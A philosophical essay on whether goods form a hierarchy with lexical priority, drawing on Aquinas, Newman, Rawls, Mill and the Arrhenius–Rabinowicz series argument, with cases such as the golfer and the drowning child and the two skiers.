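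McInerny makes the points needed for an answer but does not connect them. Rest has a place even while others are in need, because a community whose members never rested would serve nobody well. The golfer's help is necessary because only he can reach this child in time. Many people can relieve a famine, so he can do his share without giving up golf.

### Other accounts of the order

McInerny ranks one good above another when the lower is for the sake of the higher, but other Thomists give the hierarchy a different foundation. According to Shea, Benedict Ashley bases it on the metaphysical structure of human powers. Shea says that in the mainstream classical view, the powers of reason and the kinds of knowledge that fulfil them come first.

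White, in *Truthfulness, the Common Good, and the Hierarchy of Goods*, builds the hierarchy out of common goods, so that the principle about the golfer would be part of it from the start. He orders human loves by how widely people share the good each one aims at. Self-love aims at one's own good, friendship at goods shared with people one knows, justice at a good shared with strangers, and love of God at the good of the whole universe. Each wider love improves the narrower ones. A person with friends wants to live in their company and not merely to stay alive, and a person who cares about strangers loves friends better as a result.

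White is answering Grisez, who complained that older natural law theories turned the goods of this life into instruments of religion. If loving God makes someone a better friend, friendship has not become a mere instrument. But White focuses on how the loves support one another and says little about what to do when they compete for time. He also ranks goods by who shares in them, which does not by itself place knowledge above play.

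*"Goods" Without Normative Order to the Good Life, Happiness, or God*, a polemic against new natural law theory on the Thomist website Thomistica, suggests how to connect the two rankings. It argues that ends such as truth and justice are nobler than merely private goods because more people can share in them, and that we want life both in itself and for the sake of these nobler ends. The post describes goods as "co-measured" by how close they stand to the ultimate end. McInerny avoids talk of commensuration except in a very loose sense, but the difference is mainly one of wording, since the post also rejects any calculus of goods.

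The post asks new natural law theorists whether a plan of life must include every basic good and, if so, in what ratio. If not, it seems that someone could choose among the goods as he likes, playing all his life and leaving out religion. The question is reasonable, but McInerny's framework does not supply a ratio either. The post is less convincing when it argues that goods not ordered towards happiness would not be goods at all. This argument assumes that George is wrong to hold that knowledge gives people a reason to act without any further end.

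Koons, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, comes closest to weighing goods against each other. He thinks prudence is mainly the ability to see which of the particular goods at stake is weightier. A courageous person, for example, knows when the good to be gained is worth the risk. Koons ranks goods by levels of being, with supernatural life above natural life, the life of a community above solitary existence, and intellect above sensation.

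Koons also makes a much stronger claim about religion than McInerny does. He suggests that when two options differ only in harmony with God and one other value, it is always rational to choose the one with more harmony with God. That amounts to giving harmony with God lexical priority, although Koons otherwise weighs goods against each other. Traditional Thomists therefore agree that there is a hierarchy, but they don't all give it the same structure.

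### Shea's case for comparing goods

Steven Long and other classical natural law theorists usually base their arguments for the hierarchy on metaphysics or theology. Shea leaves such arguments aside because new natural law theorists deny that they belong in philosophical ethics. The priorities he defends hold only when other things are equal. He does not think that every pair of goods is comparable in every case, and he leaves open whether there is a greatest good or a general hierarchy.

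His simplest example is a person who falls dangerously ill and must choose between dinner with a friend and a trip to the hospital. Health clearly matters more at that moment. But the case is a weak objection to new natural law theory because, as Koons notes, its proponents accept that one good can take precedence when the realization of another depends on it. Here, the person must survive to have any more dinners with friends.

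Plans of life are a better test. Finnis holds that each basic good can reasonably seem the most important to someone who focuses on it, and that people's rankings properly reflect their temperament, upbringing and opportunities. Shea replies that we also criticize people's plans for ranking goods badly. He describes a man who spends all his free time on video games and hardly any time with his wife and children. A new natural law theorist could say that this man wrongs his family, which requires no ranking of play and friendship. That reply is harder to make about Shea's other example, a fitness enthusiast who devotes every spare hour to diet and exercise and neglects the life of the mind. This person may not be wronging anyone, but the plan still seems poor.

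Shea's best argument concerns the golfer. Suppose the child is swimming happily and asks the golfer to come in because it would be more fun. The Golden Rule applies to the same two people, but it no longer requires him to leave his game. The child now has less to lose, so applying the rule seems to involve comparing goods.

Koons quotes Finnis's answer, which is that applying the Golden Rule does require comparing burdens, but that we compare them by feeling and cannot do so by reason. Koons objects that feelings guide us only as evidence that something is good. If neither good were really better, a stronger feeling for one of them would not be evidence of anything. The objection is persuasive here, because the golfer would be making a mistake if he felt more strongly about his score than about the child.

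Shea's conclusion gives McInerny part of what he needs. It supports the judgment that a child's life matters more than an hour of golf, but it does not show that contemplation is better than friendship. Shea also thinks that comparing goods cannot settle what to do by itself, since the nature of the act, the person's intention and the circumstances also count. A priority that holds only when other things are equal avoids fanaticism, because it does not forbid golf during a famine, but the person still has to judge when other things are equal.

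### Free choice

An argument from new natural law theorists would rule out most such comparisons in advance. Baur (2005) summarizes Joseph Boyle's version in *Incommensurable Goods, Alternative Possibilities, and the Self-Refutation of the Self-Refutation of Determinism*. If two options had a common standard of desirability, a person could calculate which offered more. The calculation would settle the matter, so a real choice would be neither necessary nor possible.

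Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990), in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*, use the argument against theories on which people should choose whichever option promises the most good. They define an "unqualifiedly" greater good as one that includes whatever it is greater than. If one of two options promises such a good, every reason for taking the other option is also a reason for taking this one, and there are further reasons for taking this one. Someone could still take the other option on impulse, but she could not choose it for a reason.

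Robert McKim and Peter Simpson, critics of Boyle and colleagues, imagine a woman called Jane who can buy a second house or give the money to the poor. Jane judges that giving would do more good, but she buys the house. Boyle and colleagues agree that people make choices like this, but they think the house offers things that the gift does not, perhaps family vacations and closer ties with her husband and children. They argue that Jane has a choice because the good of the gift is different from that of the house and not greater without qualification.

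A Thomist can accept almost all of this, because the argument depends on the definition of "greater." McInerny does not claim that a higher good contains everything in the goods below it. Rescuing the child does not give the golfer his hour of play, so he still has some reason to play on, even though it is a bad one to act on. Only complete happiness fits the definition, and in that case Aquinas accepts the consequence. He says, in a passage that Koons quotes, that the will cannot reject a good that lacks nothing. Any other good lacks something, and a person who considers what it lacks can turn it down.

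Koons uses this passage to locate freedom in what people attend to. Someone who chose the worse option could have looked at the features that made the other one better, and is responsible for not doing so. Koons also offers replies that concede more to Boyle. Perhaps only a few life-shaping choices are free and our characters determine the rest, as the philosopher Robert Kane believes, though Koons admits that this gives up the support of everyday experience. Or perhaps people are free partly because they do not know which option is better. Awkwardly, wiser people would then have fewer free choices.

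Koons also points out that even a complete ranking of outcomes leaves many decisions open if there is no measure of how much better one outcome is than another. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the order alone does not determine whether to take B for certain or to gamble on getting A at the risk of getting C. Almost every decision involves some risk, including the decision to stop deliberating and act.

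Boyle and colleagues can still ask why the higher good is better if the lower one offers something it lacks. McInerny answers that the higher good is better because of its place in the order of ends. Boyle and colleagues deny that there is such an order, so the argument from free choice leaves the original disagreement unresolved.

### Rawls on dominant ends

The political philosopher John Rawls objects to hierarchies with a single end at the top. He takes his terms from Hardie's *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (1965), which distinguishes an inclusive end, the achievement of many aims together, from a dominant end, the object of one supreme desire. Hardie thinks Aristotle should have treated happiness as an inclusive end but explicitly treated it as a dominant one, with philosophy as the object of the supreme desire.

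In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains why a dominant end is tempting. People have many aims and no ready standard for comparing them. If all their other aims were means to one end, every decision would be a choice of means, and in principle anyone could find the best one.

Rawls thinks a dominant end demands too much. Such an end is "at least lexically prior to all other aims," so pursuing it takes absolute precedence. He cites Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, for whom the service of God is the only reason to prefer health to sickness or a long life to a short one. He also reads Aquinas as allowing play and friendship only so far as they advance the vision of God or at least do not hinder it. Rawls grants that subordinating everything to one end breaks no principle of rational choice, but he says it "strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad."

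Rawls adds that religious versions of the view look less extreme because their end is vague. Where God's intentions are unclear, a believer who wants to serve God above all has the same trouble balancing goods as everyone else. His two complaints come close to George's dilemma, since the hierarchy is fanatical if its end is definite and uninformative if its end is vague.

Rawls gives no argument for moving from "all other ends are subordinate" to "the highest end is lexically prior." He himself says that people often pursue a final aim partly because it furthers another, and he considers this mutual support important to rational plans. Someone can therefore want friendship both for itself and for the sake of God, without having to give up a friend for the slightest gain in devotion. Rawls's charge fits Loyola, as Rawls describes him, better than it fits McInerny, because if serving God is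 the only reason to prefer health, health has no worth of its own. McInerny also doesn't promise a method that always finds the best answer.

These replies work less well when two goods conflict and no rearrangement can save both. Shea discusses Thomas More, who was executed for refusing, on grounds of conscience, to support Henry VIII's break with Rome. More put God above his own life and his family's security, and few people think he was mad. But he was refusing to do something he believed gravely wrong, which is different from leaving a friend in trouble to spend longer at prayer. A Thomist who held that prayer must always come before the friend would accept the absolute precedence that Rawls finds inhuman. McInerny does not hold this, since he thinks the duty to honor God does not cancel the duties of family life.

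## Whether Aquinas gives higher goods absolute precedence

Rawls read Aquinas as giving the highest end absolute precedence over everything else. Aquinas states no general rule for comparing options in the relevant passages, so we have to infer one from his remarks on particular goods. In some of these he seems to set no limit on what the higher good outweighs, but in others he tells people to choose the lower good. In one case, the conflicting remarks are only an article apart.

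Much of the conflict disappears if we ask what question Aquinas is answering in each passage. Sometimes he compares how excellent two goods are in themselves, sometimes he advises which to choose in particular circumstances, and sometimes he identifies an act that nobody may ever will, whatever the benefits. Lexical priority is a rule about choice, so his remarks about excellence or forbidden acts support it only with further argument.

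### Grace, souls and bodies

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asks whether God's greatest work is justification, the act by which God makes a sinner just. One objection is that justification benefits one person, whereas creation produced the good of the whole universe. Aquinas replies that the good of the universe is greater than the good of one person only if both goods are of the same kind. Grace differs in kind from natural goods because it gives a person a share in God's own life, and the grace in one person is greater than the natural good of the entire universe.

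Aquinas's claim has the form that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call strong superiority, because it ranks one person's grace, a small amount of the higher good, above all the natural good there is. His reason, that the two goods differ in kind, also suggests that adding a second universe would not change the result. But strong superiority is a little weaker than lexical priority, and Aquinas is ranking things God has done by their excellence, not ranking options that anyone has to choose between. In the same article he distinguishes senses of "great". He says that creation is the greatest work in the way it is done, because God makes the world out of nothing, and that the glory of heaven is greater than grace absolutely, although grace goes further beyond what its recipients deserve.

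A phrase from *The Works of Mercy (Almsgiving)*, another question of the *Summa*, supports the lexical reading better. An objector argues that people who give alms in the hope of a spiritual benefit commit simony, the sin of giving something material in return for something spiritual. Aquinas replies that they are not trying to buy the benefit, because they know that spiritual goods "infinitely exceed" bodily ones. They hope to merit it through the love with which they give. If the difference is infinite, no sum of money could match even a small spiritual good, which rules out a weighted ranking of their worth. Yet one article earlier Aquinas says that we should feed someone who is dying of hunger rather than teach him. He can hold both views only if the infinite difference in worth does not determine what we should do for the starving man.

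The order of charity is the order in which people should love God, themselves and others. Aquinas says that it places our neighbor's soul above our own body, because a neighbor can share with us in the fullness of happiness, whereas the body receives happiness only by overflow from the soul. Treating this order as a lexical rule would require people to ruin their health for even the smallest improvement in anyone's soul.

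Aquinas says that each person has immediate care of his own body, but not of his neighbor's welfare, "except perhaps in cases of urgency." Charity therefore does not require anyone to risk his body unless he has a particular duty to do so, though a person who volunteers shows the perfection of charity. Someone who thinks Aquinas gives higher goods lexical priority can accept this, because ranking options from better to worse need not make the best one compulsory. But on this reading, the passage shows only that taking the risk is admirable when a neighbor's welfare is at stake. It gives no reason to think Aquinas would admire it if the neighbor had almost nothing to gain.

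### Newman on suffering and sin

John Henry Newman, an English convert who later became a cardinal, made a much bolder statement in *The Social State of Catholic Countries* (1850). He was answering Anglicans who hesitated to become Catholics because Catholic countries seemed backward. He said that the Church thinks it better for the sun and moon to fall, and for all the millions on earth to starve "in extremest agony", than for one soul to commit "one single venial sin". A venial sin is a lesser sin that does not cut a person off from God, as a mortal sin does. His examples are a lie that harms nobody and the theft of a farthing.

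Mills (2020), in *It is Better for Sun and Moon to Drop from Heaven*, calls this one of Newman's most notorious lines and wishes it were untrue. The WM Review's *Did Cardinal Newman want to “rethink” the papacy?* reprints a later passage in which Newman repeated the claim and said he had "nothing to withdraw."

In Newman's comparison, the least sin is worse than any amount of suffering. This has the same form as Aquinas's remark on grace, with evils in place of goods. Newman limits the comparison with the words "so far as temporal affliction goes". A real famine would also lead people into many sins, such as theft and despair, so comparing it with a single lie would not compare suffering alone with sin.

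Newman then says that the Church would rather save the soul of one Calabrian bandit than lay a hundred railway lines across Italy or reform the sanitation of every city in Sicily, except so far as those works served some spiritual good. This would be lexical priority if it were a rule for everybody, but Newman is describing the Church's particular task. He says that nobody may fairly blame the Church for not inventing a steam engine until people blame the state for not making saints. Aquinas's physician similarly seeks health without limit, though health is not the patient's ultimate end.

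Even within its own task, the Church as Newman describes it directs its efforts against the sins that separate people from God. Its clergy preach against venial sins but bear with them for the sake of a greater spiritual good, because by attempting more they might lose everything.

### Why a forbidden act is not just a bad option

Newman's claim suggests one reason why a person should refuse to lie even to save millions. If sin is the worst of evils, avoiding it comes first. Aquinas explains such refusals differently, and a case in *Whether spiritual goods should be foregone on account of scandal* shows the difference. Suppose you could prevent someone else's mortal sin by committing a venial one. The mortal sin is far worse, and you would not lose your salvation by committing the venial sin. Someone whose first priority was to minimize sin in the world would commit it.

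Aquinas says this advice contradicts itself. If you ought to do the act, it is no longer a sin, because a sin "cannot be a matter of choice." People do choose to sin, so he must mean that a person ought never to choose a sin.

A defender of the lexical reading could answer that each person should put their own innocence before other people's. Aquinas comes close to this when he says that nobody should commit a mortal sin to keep another person from sinning, because the order of charity puts one's own spiritual welfare before another's. But a person who ranked his own innocence first would still commit a venial sin today to save himself from a mortal sin tomorrow. Aquinas's argument rules this out too, because the contradiction does not depend on whose sin the act would prevent. His prohibition removes sinful options before any ranking begins, instead of ranking them with the rest as a lexical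 rule would.

Circumstances still affect which acts are sins. Aquinas adds that an idle word, one said to no purpose, is a venial sin, but the same word is neither idle nor sinful if there is a good reason for it. He reasons similarly about property. In the question on almsgiving, he says that people in extreme need hold all things in common, so a starving person who finds nobody willing to give may take what someone else owns. Another person may take it for him if there is no other way to help.

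Newman condemned stealing a farthing "without excuse", and on Aquinas's account hunger of this sort would be an excuse. The goods at stake can therefore help determine whether the prohibition covers an act, although they cannot justify an act that it does cover. Newman's other example, lying, is harder to excuse, because someone who thinks that every lie is a sin cannot appeal to the circumstances.

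### Contemplation and the needs of the present life

Aquinas separates excellence from choice most explicitly in *The active life in comparison with the contemplative life*. The contemplative life seeks the truth about God, while the active life consists of outward works, mostly for other people. Aquinas calls the contemplative life "simply more excellent" and supports this with eight reasons from Aristotle. For example, contemplation uses the intellect, which is the best thing in us, and it needs fewer possessions. People love it more for its own sake, whereas the active life serves something else.

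Aquinas then says that in a particular case one should prefer the active life because of the needs of the present life. He quotes Aristotle's remark that being wise is better than being rich, but that being rich is better for a person in need. He cites the same passage when he says that we should feed the starving before teaching them. He does not suggest in either place that need makes wealth or food a more excellent good than wisdom.

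The active life can be more necessary than the contemplative life, though it is less excellent. Aquinas quotes Pope Gregory the Great, who taught that people can enter heaven without the contemplative life if they do what good they can, but cannot enter it if they neglect that good. An objector argues that the active life must be higher because it directs contemplation, as the military art directs bridle-making. Aquinas replies that the active life only prescribes works that prepare people for contemplation, and so serves contemplation rather than commanding it.

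Another objector says that nobody should leave a greater thing for a lesser one, yet the Church takes men out of contemplative life to make them bishops. Aquinas answers that they leave because of some necessity and do not have to forsake contemplation altogether, so the change comes "by way not of subtraction but of addition." This understates the loss, since two articles later he says that nobody can be busy with outward works and give himself to contemplation at the same time. The new bishop must therefore lose some hours of contemplation, and Aquinas thinks he should accept this. If contemplation had lexical priority, other people's needs could not justify the loss.

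### Riches and poverty in the Summa contra Gentiles

Aquinas combines ordering, compensation and something like absolute precedence in one short chapter of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, where he answers critics of people who choose poverty for religious reasons. It is chapter 133 of the third book in most editions and chapter 134 in Joseph Rickaby's translation, where it is titled *In what the Good of Poverty consists*.

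Aquinas holds that riches are good only as far as they serve virtue, and that people's needs differ. A contemplative needs only enough to stay alive, but someone in active life also needs the means to help others. The same fortune can be good for a person who uses it well and bad for someone it makes anxious, greedy or proud.

Aquinas begins to speak of losses and gains when he discusses poverty. He says it is useful to people who use the freedom it gives them for better things, and harmful to people who use it for worse ones. Insofar as it takes away their ability to help others and support themselves, it is purely an evil. He makes an exception for someone who can no longer give material help but attends more freely to God, because this loss can be "compensated for by a greater good" (*Contra Gentiles*, trans. Vernon Bourke).

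Here Aquinas lets a gain in a higher good make up for a loss in a lower one, which lexical priority also allows. A weighted ranking would also let a large enough gain in a lower good make up for a loss in a higher one, but Aquinas does not say here that enough almsgiving would make up for lost contemplation. The chapter therefore uses the language of compensation without giving a clear case of a weighted ranking.

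Aquinas says that supporting one's own life is so necessary that no other good can compensate for losing it, and that nobody should deprive himself of the means of life "under the pretext of obtaining another good." If any good in the chapter has absolute precedence, it is this one. But Aquinas ranks the life of the body below virtue and contemplation, so a lexical order with survival at the top would reverse his hierarchy.

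Aquinas also does not give survival lexical priority. A lexical ranker who put survival first would always seek more security before considering anything else. Aquinas says that the contemplative needs very little, and that a form of poverty is more praiseworthy the less worry it involves. On his view, the contemplative must have enough food but has no reason to seek more.

Even this requirement has exceptions. In *Of God and His Creatures*, Rickaby's translation of the work, Aquinas replies to a critic who thinks that giving everything away is an extreme and therefore a vice. He says that risking death can be an act of fortitude, and that this goes far beyond giving up one's possessions. In the question on almsgiving, he says that a man must not give away what he and his children need to live. But he would praise the man for giving it to save someone on whom the Church or the state depended,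 because the common good comes before one's own.

These passages are consistent if "no other good" means no other private good. On this reading, a person may give his life for his city but may not starve himself to have more time for prayer. Aquinas does not state this restriction in the chapter on poverty, but without it he would contradict what he says about almsgiving.

The chapter uses three kinds of language for different questions. The first is about rank, where virtue is more excellent than riches and sets the measure for them. The second is about whether to become poor, a choice that depends on what a particular person would lose and how he would use his freedom. The third is about what is forbidden, and here nobody may will to starve himself for a private advantage.

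John D. Jones, in *Poverty as Malum Simpliciter* (2001), draws a related distinction between poverty as a condition people live in and poverty as an action. This distinction helps explain how Aquinas can call poverty purely an evil and also praise it. Lacking food or the means to help a neighbor is bad in itself, while giving up riches can be good if it removes an obstacle to spiritual life. Aquinas therefore denies that poverty is better the greater it is.

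### Whether needs are only means

A defender of the lexical reading can reply that the passages about need concern only means. The student in the earlier example who ranked study first still worked three hours a day, because a hungry student learns less. Before the chapter on riches, Aquinas sets out an argument against people who think they should leave their food entirely to God. On this argument, it is foolish to want an end and neglect what serves it. Nobody can live without sleeping and eating, though both interrupt contemplation, and a person who refused all concern for such things might as well refuse to open his mouth to eat or to step out of the way of a falling stone.

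This reply explains why a poor man should earn money before he studies philosophy, and why contemplatives should not starve themselves. Food now makes contemplation possible later. It also explains why nothing seems worth trading for survival. Someone who dies loses every later opportunity to pursue the higher good in this world, so even a person who valued food only as a means would rarely have reason to give up the last of it.

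The bishop is harder to explain on a lexical reading, since he gives up contemplation to meet other people's needs. The lexical reader can reply that the highest good is the love of God, not contemplation. Aquinas says that contemplation is generally more meritorious than active work because it concerns God more directly. But he adds that a person may leave contemplation for a time out of an abundant love of God, so that God's will may be done, and may then merit more than someone who contemplates. On this reading the bishop loses some contemplation but gains in love, which ranks higher. The lexical reader can also point out that Aquinas never permits a sin, the one thing that directly opposes this love, for the sake of a lower good.

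This reading is coherent, and it fits Aquinas's view that a person's perfection lies in charity. But if we put charity first, the lexical rule no longer helps us choose between feeding a hungry man and teaching him. Charity requires whichever he needs more, so we have to judge his needs first. Aquinas also doesn't value the man's food only as a preparation for lessons. He quotes Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan, who says that whoever neglects a person dying of hunger is killing him, and this would be just as true if the man had no interest in learning.

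What Aquinas says about a person's station in life is even harder to reconcile with a lexical reading. He distinguishes what people need to survive from what they need to live in a way that suits their position. Giving alms out of what meets the second need is good but not required. But he says it would normally be "disordered" to give away so much that one could no longer live and do business in a suitable way. A respectable household, though a modest good, therefore limits the works of mercy that a person might do out of love for God.

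The lexical reader could answer that a judge or a merchant needs a certain household to do his work, which serves other people. That may be part of Aquinas's reason, but he also says that this kind of necessity has no exact boundary and a person could lose many things and still live suitably. He removes the limit for people who enter religious life. For everyone else, how much to keep depends partly on how badly others need it and how hard it would be to replace, since he also removes the limit for those who can easily recover what they give, and he praises people who give up what suits their position when someone is in extreme need or the state is in great need. If works of mercy had absolute precedence over a comfortable position, even a slight need would justify giving it up.

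## The case for lexical priority and the objections to it

Aquinas's remarks do not commit him to lexical priority, but later philosophers have defended it, or something close to it, without relying on him. Some claim that the higher good is strongly superior, meaning that any amount of it is better than any amount of the lower good. Others claim only that it is weakly superior, meaning that a large enough amount of it is better than any amount of the lower good.

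### Why more of a lower good might never be enough

The philosopher James Griffin compares fifty years at a very high level of well-being with a much longer life that is only just worth living. The fifty years contain close relationships, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, an appreciation of beauty and the chance to accomplish something. In the longer life none of these is possible, and simple pleasures slightly exceed the pains. Griffin thinks the fifty good years are better than any number of years of the other life. He calls this "discontinuity", and it is a case of weak superiority. Derek Parfit preferred a century of ecstasy to an eternity of potatoes and muzak (bland background music), even though every day of that eternity would be worth living.

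The examples are persuasive because the extra years add only more of what the poor life already has. Anyone who accepts weighted ranking must hold that enough muzak would make up for never having had a friend.

Superiority also avoids what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If we rank populations by adding up welfare, then for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Many people find this unacceptable. It does not follow if enough very happy lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living.

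In 1930 W. D. Ross made a stronger claim. He thought it likely that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue, because virtue begins "at a point higher on the scale of value than pleasure ever reaches." If so, a slight gain in one person's patience is worth more than a lifetime of pleasure for everybody. Griffin's claim does not imply this, because it allows that one day of the excellent life may be worth less than many ordinary years.

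Ross did not think that duties have a fixed order of this kind. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) lists Ross's ethics among the theories on which enough of any good can outweigh any reason for acting. That view is hard to combine with Ross's ranking of goods if people have a duty to promote both virtue and pleasure.

### Mill on higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who know two pleasures well are the judges of their quality. A pleasure is superior in quality if these judges prefer it and "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure". On the standard reading, Mill thought that intellectual pleasures are always better than merely sensory ones, whatever the quantities. Huemer notes that Booher and Schmidt-Petri question this reading.

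Mill's wording gives the doubters some support. He says that a pleasure is superior if the judges would not give it up for any quantity of the lower pleasure that their "nature is capable of." He does not say that every superior pleasure passes this test, so some might be better in quality and still be worth giving up for enough of a lower one. The test also covers only as much of the lower pleasure as the judges can enjoy. If someone can enjoy at most 900 units of sensory pleasure, and an intellectual pleasure is worth 1,000, they will never trade it away even if they merely add up the units. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), a paper on algorithms for dividing goods fairly, similarly treats lexicographic preferences as additive preferences with large gaps between the weights.

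Jonathan Riley, who defends the lexical reading, argues that a utilitarian must hold either that a higher pleasure is worth some finite number of lower ones or that it is worth infinitely more. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that he assumes each lower pleasure adds the same value as the one before. If each adds less, their total may never pass a certain limit, and a higher pleasure of finite value can exceed that limit. They also object that if one higher pleasure had infinite value, it is hard to see how two could be better than one.

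Another weakness of Mill's test is that no judge has experienced an unlimited amount of any pleasure. The judges' preferences are therefore good evidence about amounts that fit into a human life, but much poorer evidence about larger amounts.

### Rawls's lexical order and its condition

The term "lexical priority" comes from Rawls. Although he criticised dominant ends, he put his own principles of justice in a lexical order. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the principle that inequalities must benefit the worst off. A society may not give up basic liberties to become richer, at least once it is prosperous enough for people to exercise them.

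In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that the earlier principles in a lexical order must set definite and limited requirements that a society can fully meet, because otherwise the later ones will never come into play. Equal liberty can come first because a society can achieve it and then turn to other things, unlike a principle of producing as much happiness as possible, since there is nearly always more to produce. Even with this condition, Rawls considered a lexical order a useful approximation and doubted that it could be strictly correct in general.

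Most of the goods that philosophers have ranked highest fail Rawls's condition. People can always become wiser or more virtuous, so someone who ranks wisdom first will hardly ever find two options that tie on it. A defender of lexical priority can meet the condition by ranking a minimum amount of the higher good first. If a student must study for two hours a day, all plans with at least two hours of study tie, and money can decide between them. Aquinas treats the contemplative's need for food in roughly this way. But someone who adopts a minimum gives up the claim, which Ross made for virtue, that every gain in the higher good outranks every gain in the lower.

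### The series argument

Small steps often connect a superior good to an inferior one. Suppose ten steps lead down from Griffin's excellent life to one that is barely worth living, each making life only slightly worse. It seems that a much longer life could make up for a slight drop in quality. Say that ten times the length is always enough. Then five hundred years one step down are at least as good as the fifty excellent years, and five thousand years two steps down are at least as good as the five hundred. After ten steps, five hundred billion years of barely worthwhile life are at least as good as the fifty excellent years.

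Griffin denies this conclusion, so he must hold that no amount of extra length makes up for the loss at one step or more. At such a step, some number of years at one level is better than any number of years at the level just below.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that every finite series of this kind contains such a break. Suppose that, of three goods A, B and C, m units of A are better than any amount of C. If those m units are also better than any amount of B, there is a break between A and B. If they are not, some amount of B is at least as good as m units of A and therefore better than any amount of C, so the break is between B and C. For a longer series, we repeat the reasoning one step at a time. The proof assumes that any two amounts can be compared and that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at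 least as good as z.

The break can be less drastic than it sounds. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example, which they admit is artificial, of three objects worth 5, 3 and 2, where each further object of the same type adds half as much value as the one before.

| Type | One object | Two | Three | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
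| C | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One A is better than any number of Cs, because one A is worth 5 and the total value of Cs cannot exceed 4. Yet three Bs are better than one A, and three Cs are better than one B, so A is not strongly superior to B, nor B to C. Each is only weakly superior to the next, since two As are better than any number of Bs, and two Bs are better than any number of Cs.

Under the same halving rule, weak superiority holds even between objects that hardly differ in value. Nine objects worth 3 each are together worth about 5.988, while any number of objects worth 2.99 each are together worth less than 5.98. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz conclude that we can respond to the series argument either by denying that any of the goods is superior to any other, or by accepting superiority but no longer thinking of it as a radical difference in value.

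Griffin cannot easily use the halving rule, because he says the lower good fails to add up even though each further amount keeps its full value. Suppose instead that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good always gives a whole at least as good, an assumption Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call independence. If ten ordinary years are at least as good as one excellent year, we can replace fifty excellent years one at a time, and the resulting five hundred ordinary years will be at least as good as the fifty. So fifty excellent years can be better than any number of ordinary years only if a single excellent year is too.

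If independence holds, weak superiority implies strong superiority, so Griffin's moderate claim becomes as bold as Ross's. The break in the series also becomes drastic, because at some step a single year must be better than any number of years that are only slightly worse. Anyone who totals each good separately and then ranks the totals lexically accepts independence, and so has to accept a drastic break.

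### Vagueness, incomparability and acceptance

Some defenders of superiority reply that the location of the break is vague, just as there is no exact number of grains at which a collection becomes a heap. This explains why nobody can say where the break is. But on one common view of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. Every way of drawing this line puts a break somewhere, so it is still true that there is one.

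The reply works better in a logic with degrees of truth. Suppose each of the ten claims that extra length makes up for a slight loss is true to degree 0.9, where 1 is completely true. In some of these logics the ten shortfalls of 0.1 add up, so the conclusion can be completely false even though no single step looked wrong. A defender who uses this version must still accept that each step is slightly less than completely true.

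Denying that all amounts can be compared is only a limited defence of lexical priority. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that even then, at some step in the series, there is an amount of the higher good that no amount of the next good is better than. *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology* (2021) offers a different defence, arguing that rankings of populations without lexical superiority face a similar dilemma. If that is right, the series argument gives us little reason to prefer rankings without lexical superiority.

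One can also accept the break. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this implausible for pleasures that differ slightly in intensity, but less troubling if well-being includes things such as achievement. In Griffin's example, the break might most naturally come where the last friendship or the last bit of understanding disappears, although these also fade by degrees.

Superiority among goods also affects what we can say about evils. Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, considers views on which enough very happy lives are better than any number of barely good ones, or enough terrible lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones. Baker rejects the claim about terrible lives because of a series of lives that starts with one of agony. Each step either shortens the life by half a second or slightly reduces the pain, until only one second of barely noticeable pain remains. It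 seems incredible that at some step no number of the slightly milder lives could be worse than a single life from the step before.

If we give up superiority among bad lives but keep it among good ones, we get the strange result that a fixed number of wonderful lives can outweigh any number of terrible ones. Enough wonderful lives are better than any number of barely good lives, and barely good lives can outweigh any number of barely bad ones, so enough wonderful lives outweigh any number of barely bad lives. But for any number of terrible lives, some number of barely bad lives is worse, so the wonderful lives outweigh the terrible ones too. A world of torture would then be good overall as long as it contained enough bliss. We can avoid this by accepting superiority among bad lives after all, or by denying that barely good lives can outweigh barely bad ones. Baker expects many to choose the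 denial but finds it ad hoc, since its defenders agree that each barely good life makes the world better.

### The argument from risk

In the comparisons so far, the person choosing knows what each option will bring. Suppose instead that someone ranks friendship lexically above money, and that a better-paid job would raise her chance of losing a friend by one in a billion. If any increase in that chance counts as a loss of the higher good, she has to refuse the job at any salary. Nearly every choice changes her chance of losing a friend by at least that much, so she could hardly ever choose on the basis of money.

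Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for absolute prohibitions in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes their example of two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Your moral theory requires you to shoot a skier who means to kill and absolutely forbids you to shoot one who is unaware of the danger.

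You cannot be certain what either skier knows, so you need a limit on the risk. Suppose you may shoot a skier if the chance that he is innocent is below 10 percent. For each skier it is 6 percent, so you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6 percent, so it seems that you may not shoot both. If you judge each shot separately, you may shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which seems absurd.

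Huemer extends the problem to rankings of goods. Parfit thought that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away. You could help many people whose lives are barely worth living, or support two artists who will each give up art unless they receive $10,000. Huemer asks how likely a masterpiece must be before supporting the artists takes priority over helping the poor.

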